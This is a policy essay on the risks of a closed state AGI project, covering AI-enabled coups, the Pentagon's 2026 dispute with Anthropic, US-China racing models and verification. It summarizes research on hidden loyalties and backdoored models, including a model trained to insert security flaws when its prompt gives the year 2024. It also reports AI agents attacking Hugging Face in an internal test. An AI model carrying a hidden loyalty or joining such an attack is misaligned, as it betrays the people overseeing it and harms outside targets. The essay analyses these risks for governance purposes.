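*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. It concludes that even one person might be able to do this, including in an established democracy, and that this person could be a head of state, a military commander or the leader of an AI company. The paper identifies three risk factors, and a state project that releases nothing would affect each one differently.

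One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders. If a president could replace officials and soldiers with systems trained to obey the president, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order. Withholding models adds little to this danger, because a government could also buy obedient AI from a company. State ownership adds more, because the people giving the orders would also control how engineers trained the model, and no outside supplier could object.

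Someone could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to pass its tests and behave normally until it has a chance to help that person take power. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that something similar is technically possible. They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model that helped build its successors might also pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

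A state project would have mixed effects on hidden loyalties. Strict vetting could stop a spy or a rogue engineer from planting one, and a company's chief executive would lose the opportunity. But secrecy would leave fewer independent experts to detect one that a senior official had ordered. The loss of outside scrutiny could easily outweigh the benefit of vetting, since the person giving the order may also be in charge of security.

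Withholding most clearly affects exclusive access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a small group could have sole access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. The group might use them to gain power gradually, without an obvious moment when soldiers or judges could refuse to cooperate. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow much larger. A company can have exclusive access too, but a government already has an army, a police force and the legal power to demand information.

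### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had already compared one Western AGI project with several for Forethought, in the note that also considered theft. They expect a single project to concentrate power by absorbing its rivals' resources, and to remove the competitors with the best knowledge and the strongest motive to expose its misconduct. The public would get worse AI services, because no rival would push the project to sell better ones sooner. They think the project would also have closer ties to the government, partly because a president with limited time can deal more closely with one project than with several.

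A well-designed project could avoid some of this. Many companies could adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures would be less robust than competition, because a government can repeal a rule, whereas under competition a company that stops selling good products may go out of business. Their worry applies even more strongly to a project that releases nothing, since other companies could never sell access to its models.

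Their best guess is that centralisation would probably be net bad because it concentrates power. They are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and they tell anyone who is sure that centralising would be good to be less sure. Forethought calls the comparison a rough research note, and it lists several ways in which the guess could be wrong:

- Several projects might be impossible to secure or regulate well.
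- Somebody might invent reliable safeguards against a coup by a single project.
- Centralisation might turn out to be inevitable, or its effect on the race with China might be better than expected.
- The danger that AI itself takes over, or that world-ending technology spreads, might matter more than the danger of dictatorship.

The last possibility explains much of the disagreement about centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship if a single project could make such a catastrophe substantially less likely. They would still need reasons to think a single project could do this, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it could. Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between a good and a bad single project is larger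 than the difference between having one project and having several.

### The case against leaving power with companies

Supporters of state control can point out that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. A chief executive answers to a board, and in some companies to a few founders who control most of the votes. Citizens can remove a government, and constitutions limit its power. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

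A company could also try to seize power. It might plant hidden loyalties in AI systems it sells to armed forces, or use an unreleased model to gain influence that no regulator understands. Companies already withhold their best models, so the alternative to sole state access may be sole access for company executives.

These are serious objections, but a company starts from a weaker position than a government. Police can arrest a company's leaders, and a court can seize its computers. If the government is the offender, the police may take orders from the people they should stop. The difference would shrink if a company's AI came to run the police or the army.

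Elections are the best argument for state control, but they work badly against secret abuses. Voters can't punish officials for using a model to spy on journalists if they never hear about it. They can still judge a government's general conduct every few years, and most people have less power than that over a company.

Most people affected by frontier AI would have no vote in the country that controlled it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares distributions of influence using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if Americans shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership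 of the world's shares.

Bostrom's comparison is rather generous to companies. Share ownership is still extremely unequal, and he notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. A foreigner with a few shares also has little power to remove a company's leaders, whereas an American voter can help remove a president. His numbers are better evidence that a US state project would be unrepresentative of the world than that a company would be accountable to it.

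### Bostrom's two vetoes

Bostrom's alternative is to let one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Each company's home government would regulate it. He argues that this could create "a kind of dual veto", because a dangerous use would need the cooperation of both the company and the government, whereas in a state project the government's decision would be enough. He also expects a company to be more transparent than a project run by the security services.

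A state project is subject to more than one veto. Congress can refuse to fund a use, a judge can forbid it, and the project's own staff can refuse to carry it out. A company's veto adds to these only if the company is independent of the government. A firm that depends on the government for contracts, chips and permission to sell may not dare to use its veto.

Bostrom is aware of the problem. The US government can already influence arms makers through its purchases, security clearances and officials stationed at their factories, and it can invoke the Defense Production Act. He thinks AGI companies could be even more exposed to expropriation than arms makers, because they might earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs. He also thinks effective oversight may require unusually close ties between company and government if AI advances too quickly for ordinary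 regulation. Such ties could make the company less willing to refuse government demands.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how their relationship with Anthropic broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

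Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer too little protection.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the restrictions would have limited it little in practice. But the department could still reasonably object to them on principle, since an elected government might not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it can carry out.

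At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

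Anthropic refused again. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways.

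| | Section 3252 of US military law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

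The California judge, Rita Lin, had ruled for Anthropic in an early decision on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In August she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. By then the government had abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that officials were still seeking a contract with Anthropic after calling it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

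The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. In September the majority held that the second law requires no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's objection that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

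The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws define risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished the California decision without rejecting its reasoning. The courts did disagree about the motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

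Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 3 December there were no reports of a decision.

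### How much of a veto did Anthropic have?

Anthropic's refusal had some effect because the company kept its two restrictions, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purpose. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns.

The more companies there are that can do the work, the less likely they are to all refuse an abusive request. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance of refusing. If only one company can do the work, the government fails to get help 80% of the time. With three companies, that falls to 51%, and with five, to 33%. Bostrom's company veto is strongest when one company is far ahead, but such a lead also makes the company itself most dangerous. Competition puts comparable models in more hands, so opponents may be better able to resist an abuse once it begins.

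A refusal can also be expensive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other companies will have noticed that risk. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the appeals ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

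Even if the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic could not have made sure it obeyed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Training gave the company more influence, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks may refuse them wherever it runs. A state project would also control the training, and could remove those refusals without anyone else's consent.

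Anthropic's greatest advantage may have been that it could take the government to court. The case revealed three months of emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official, along with Hegseth's threats. Technology trade associations, civil liberties groups, retired military officers, OpenAI and Google employees, and 149 former judges filed briefs on Anthropic's side. This supports Bostrom's view that a company has more connections to the rest of society than a secret government project. If engineers in a state project had refused the same request, their managers might have moved them to other work.

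The government has a far stronger veto than the company. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, whereas Anthropic could only decline to help and then spend months in court. Bostrom is right that separate ownership adds a check, but the 2026 cases suggest that this check is weak against a determined government. It would be even weaker if the government owned half the company or was its main customer.

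### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

Reports described by The Cairo Review suggest that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If they are right, then because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, part of the Pentagon was using Anthropic's most capable model after the Pentagon had designated the company a risk.

The California court's order confirms less than this, stating that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". The order also says that by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, so attacking a foreign network would not necessarily have violated it. Neither fact establishes whether the NSA used Mythos in an attack, which networks the agency examined, or whether it broke into any. Looking for weaknesses in a network can be an early step in an attack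 or part of planning a defence.

Most capable governments spy on rivals' networks, so that is not the kind of abuse of power considered here. The danger is that a model that can break into a foreign ministry's computers could probably break into a domestic opposition party's too. In the United States, the main protections against such domestic use are legal limits on surveillance and the people who apply them.

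Outsiders might not learn about such an abuse even if a private company supplies the model. Anthropic can't see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it might not know whether officials had used it against Americans. The engineers it has placed inside the NSA might find out, but they presumably have clearances that forbid them to talk about it.

### Which checks survive if AI replaces the project's staff?

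Few people knew about the warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush approved after the attacks of September 2001. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify part of it as lawful. He and several other senior officials were ready to resign, and Bush changed the programme. The public did not learn of the programme until December 2005, so neither voters nor journalists could have forced the change.

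An automated project would employ fewer people who could refuse in this way. Many of Comey's colleagues knew about the problem because the government needed their legal advice or technical help. If AI wrote the legal opinions and ran the interception systems, a president might need only a few loyal aides.

One possible replacement is a model that refuses unlawful orders itself, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI not to help with coups. This could be valuable, but unlike people, who have different consciences, copies of a model share the same training, so a change that makes one copy obey will probably make the others obey too. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but this did not stop the rest.

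Officials may also see a model's refusal to follow some orders as a fault to remove. The Pentagon's fear that a model could refuse during a battle is legitimate, because a mistaken refusal might get soldiers killed. But a model that never refuses would also be more useful in a coup. Someone would have to decide in advance which orders a model should reject, and a law could stop the project's leaders from changing those rules by themselves.

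Courts and Congress depend less on the project's staff. A judge could still require a warrant for surveillance, and Congress could still cut off the money for chips and electricity. But both need to know what the project is doing. Bostrom recalls that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt's death. Courts also rely on other people to enforce their orders.

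Soldiers and police may be the most important remaining check on abuse of power. An automated AI project could spy on opponents and spread propaganda, but holding a country against its population would still require force. As long as that force is mostly human, some of its members may act as the South Korean troops did in 2024. Automating the army as well would therefore be much more dangerous than automating the project alone.

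A technical check could work without loyal staff. Bostrom suggests data centres that keep running only while enough foreign countries send them signed messages. He proposes this to protect foreign investors from confiscation, but Congress and the courts could hold some of the signing keys instead. Whoever controls the building might eventually bypass this check, and a government that built a model for national security would probably not give foreigners a way to switch it off.

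Outsiders could also use rival models to detect an abuse and defend themselves, even if few people worked on the state's project. Withholding is meant to keep comparable models from outsiders, so it would weaken this check for as long as it succeeded.

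## How would a state project change the international race?

A state project would end most of the competition between a country's own AI companies, but it could alarm rival governments into moving faster. The evidence consists of a formal model of racing, arguments about how states would behave, some history, and the first US-China talks on AI.

### How racing erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition can push developers to neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and four quantities describe the race:

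- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's value is a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **µ** sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by skipping precautions.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

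The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both then choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 points, so the team would gain 0.005 points. But it would already win half the time, and in those cases its AI would now be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005 points. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

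The chance of disaster is therefore 50%. If both teams had chosen complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, and there would have been no disaster.

Knowing more can make the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
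| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

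When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A rival could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would earn the rival about 0.2 points on average. The rival has no reason to try, because letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of half a point, which is also worth 0.2 on average. The leader can therefore be more cautious when its lead is larger or enmity is lower.

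This helps explain why merging a country's AI companies could raise or lower the chance of disaster. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company are racing, everyone's capability is public, and enmity (e) is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 53%. If the American companies merge and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to 42%. If the merger makes the two remaining teams so hostile that e rises to 1, the chance rises to 67%. In this example, the merger reduces the danger only if e stays below about 0.69.

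The example leaves out some important details. A merged project might be more capable than either company was, which would increase its lead. On the other hand, American companies probably mind each other's success less than China's, so removing a domestic rival may help less than the model implies.

Other assumptions fit companies better than states. Teams in the model cannot steal from each other, sabotage each other, go to war or negotiate a halt, but governments can do all of these. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the AI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test. Precautions also do not always slow a team down, because they can prevent incidents like that attack, which forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. The model helps show which conditions matter, but its percentages are not forecasts.

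### Would one project be faster?

A single state project might extend the American lead, mainly because it could pool the chips now divided between companies, as Hadshar and Davidson discuss in their Forethought note on centralising Western AI. With a larger lead, the US could slow down later without being overtaken, when AI was about to surpass people and safety work mattered most.

A single project could instead reduce the US lead, since it would probably be more bureaucratic and might try fewer new ideas. China might pool its own resources in response, and could do so more efficiently because its officials already steer private laboratories. It might also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Hadshar and Davidson think the race would probably intensify.

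They also doubt that ending domestic competition would help as much as it seems. Teams inside one project may still compete with each other, and regulation could limit racing between separate companies. Competition can even improve safety, because companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell to customers who want reliable products. A project that sells nothing would lose most of these incentives.

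Access to chips may affect the US lead over China more than the number of US AI projects does. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his estimate may be optimistic. But if he is even roughly right, the US could keep much of its lead without merging its AI projects.

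### Could a project that sells nothing stay ahead?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, in a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. No public research programme comes close:

| Spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by the four companies for 2026 | $725 billion |
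| US federal research and development, all fields, per year | $200 billion |
| US National Science Foundation, per year | $9 billion |
| The whole Manhattan Project, in today's prices | $30 billion |
| South Korea's planned frontier project | $3.5 billion |

Adjusting the Manhattan Project's cost only for inflation understates how large it was relative to the economy of its time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put its cost at 0.4% of US national income, which is consistent with its most expensive year. The same share of today's economy would be about $125 billion a year, which is still about a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend.

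A state project could spend less than the full $725 billion, because much of that money pays for computers that serve customers, which a project without customers would not need. If a fifth of it went towards developing frontier models, the government would need $145 billion a year, equal to almost three-quarters of the federal research budget. The US could afford this, since it spends far more on defence, but Congress would have to approve the money every year for a project whose results few members could see.

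The companies can spend so much because they and their investors expect to earn it back from customers. A government that took over their best models could rent or requisition their data centres, and the companies could keep selling older models. This could work well for a year or two. But companies that could no longer sell their best models would have less reason to build the next data centres, and the government would gradually have to pay for more of them itself.

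A state project that withheld its models could fall behind commercial developers abroad, as the US military fell behind the commercial chip industry. In the early 1960s, US military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits American companies made. Civilian demand then grew so much larger that by 1980 the Pentagon was funding a programme to bring its electronics up to commercial standards. Nuclear weapons laboratories never had this problem because there was no civilian market for bombs. AI has a huge civilian market, which foreign companies would continue to serve.

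A project would also have to keep its researchers. Pay is the easier problem, because a private contractor can run a government laboratory and pay more than civil service rates. Working conditions may matter more. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that intense surveillance and isolated networks could deter top researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large share of the best researchers are Chinese nationals, whom the US government might not trust to work on a secret project. Many scientists at Los Alamos accepted its strict security because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. An AI researcher without a similar fear could retire, or join a company in Europe or Asia.

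Withholding the best American models would probably also lead many foreign businesses to use Chinese ones and help pay for their successors. Engineers around the world would then build their tools to fit Chinese models. Xi Jinping has proposed a shared open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes this as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. China's draft export rules could limit the shift to Chinese models by keeping the strongest models' weights in China.

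A state project could probably stay ahead for a few years by using what the companies have already built. Staying ahead for a decade without customers would be much harder, unless AI was doing most of the research by then.

### Would a rival try to stop the project?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could disable another country's nuclear weapons, China and Russia would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it finished. They might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using computer viruses or conventional weapons, in the hope of avoiding a wider war.

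This leaves the project with an awkward choice about security. If China can steal its work, China keeps pace and the US gains little. If China can't, it may decide to attack instead. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, none of them very promising:

- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, in which case the US has no need to race.
- The US hides its progress, which is difficult when a project needs so much electricity and so many chips and people.
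- China believes it can still win, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, no country would make a bid for AI dominance because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert attacks that spoil training runs and ending with strikes on data centres.

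They consider an American Manhattan Project a bad idea for this reason. They describe it as gathering researchers and chips in a desert compound that satellites could easily see and a missile could destroy, and they say China would not wait for it to succeed. So a state project on one site may be easier to sabotage than several companies with data centres in many places.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions three precedents for this kind of sabotage: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The results give little reason to rely on sabotage alone. Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on Iran, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. An AI project could recover even faster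 if it kept copies of its weights elsewhere.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a sabotage standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can damage it. Withholding models makes it harder for each side to see the other's work. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear line, the launch of a weapon, whereas AI progress is gradual, so a rival might act too late or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce these dangers by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside. A government running a secret project would find the last measure hard to accept.

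Uncertainty about a rival's AI capabilities could itself make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a country can count its rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities. Two countries might go to war because each thinks it is stronger. Some experts doubt that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting nuclear weapons, but frightened leaders may act before they know whether it could.

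### Is the race unavoidable?

Whether countries can avoid racing depends partly on what they would do if they knew their rival was holding back. Supporters of racing usually treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does best by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which a country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The payoffs below combine their numbers with those in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe the view it rejects. Higher numbers are better.

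| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other 0 |

The bottom row of Katzke and Futerman's original table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but that order would contradict their explanation.

In the trust dilemma, holding back can be a country's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. If it thinks the chance that its rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could be enough to prevent a race.

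The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to fall behind. If being the only one to hold back scored −50 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above 86%. Someone who expects the loser of an AI race to lose its independence will find −50 more realistic, and will want much better inspections before agreeing to stop.

Announcing a state project could itself start a race. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that the US will hold back. With the original payoffs, they hold back too. If Washington then launches a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, their estimate might fall to 5%, and racing would make sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country should not treat its rival's behaviour as fixed, since its own choices affect whether the rival races.

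Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Two of the three authors also wrote the earlier paper against racing, so their conclusion is not fully independent of it. China could also have a secret programme. If the conclusion is right, an American crash project might provoke China to race.

Two arguments for speed are better than fear of China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so getting it earlier would help many people. Safety researchers may also need more capable models to study. The first argument is weaker for a project that releases none of its models, because the public would benefit only from the results officials chose to share. The second still applies, but only to researchers the project admits.

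### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Supporters of racing can reply that a safe pause requires a lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the US to be far enough ahead to use some of its lead for safety work when AI began to improve itself. A country that is a year ahead can stop for a month and stay ahead, which it couldn't do with a lead of only a week. Better security would also help, since a rival could close the gap by stealing the weights.

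The racing model supports this reply, because the leader is more cautious when its lead is larger. But in the model, a rival accepts defeat when it can't catch up. Katzke and Futerman expect a country to refuse defeat if it thinks losing would end its independence, so a larger lead could also make an attack more likely.

The leader also has to be willing to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson note that this might be politically difficult for a project whose stated purpose was to beat China. In the Manhattan Project, work at Los Alamos sped up even though Allied investigators had found good evidence by the end of 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds. The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, and an AI project could easily acquire one too.

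Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance above 10% of destroying the world if the alternative was losing. The Manhattan Project had a much stricter limit. Before the first test, some of its scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence the way the physicists calculated theirs, so an impatient leader could choose the most convenient estimate.

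A secure lead would probably help a government already determined to be careful, but it would do much less for one that thought speed was the only way to be safe.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have agreed on very little that either could verify. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote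 "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The aims included guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings.

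Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting despite recent arguments over chips. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement.

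That would cover far more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but it rests mainly on Bessent's account. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's official account named no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

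At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a treaty limiting development unlikely for now. Bessent insisted that the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries. By early December, neither government had announced a separate meeting of AI specialists.

The US and Chinese armed forces were making more routine progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe military encounters in Shanghai later that month. They were working slowly towards a memorandum on preventing accidents. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

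### Would secrecy make an agreement harder to check?

Arms control often fails because inspections reveal either too little to stop a country from cheating or so much that inspectors learn secrets that would help them in a war. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out a treaty on AI in general, because armies and businesses use the same technology for so many purposes. They are more hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, because building one would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Governments could make inspections safer by keeping military AI in separate buildings.

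Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker now that companies are building huge data centres for ordinary business. Analysts can estimate a data centre's electricity use from satellite photographs, but they can't tell whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a secret model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also become harder if developers could train a model across many sites or with far fewer chips.

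Releasing models makes it easier for governments to judge each other's progress. American officials could measure China's GLM-5.2 because its weights were public. If China withheld its best models, American officials would have to rely on spies and guesswork, and people tend to overestimate a rival they fear. The United States overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and built more of its own as a result.

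In the racing model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, but a state project would know its own. In the table's examples, hiding capabilities from rivals makes the race more dangerous when e is 0.5 and makes no difference when e is 1. Secrecy can reduce the danger in a more hostile race if capability matters more. For example, with two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

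A government could order its own project to stop, but to prove that it had stopped, it would have to admit foreign inspectors to a site built to exclude them. The new US-China dialogue also might not cover such a project if it is limited to pre-release testing, because a withheld model might never be released.

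## Which arrangements could keep the gains of withholding at a lower cost?

At least five other designs could keep some dangerous capabilities from criminals. This section compares each with a closed national project, in which a government trains the strongest models, keeps the weights and lets only officials use them. Developers have tried only one of the five, trusted access, at the frontier, so the case for and against the others rests mostly on argument, with some evidence from older institutions.

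### Several private developers with state-grade security

In this design, companies train their own models and hold the weights, but the government helps them reach a security level they couldn't reach alone. Customers can use any model that regulators allow companies to sell.

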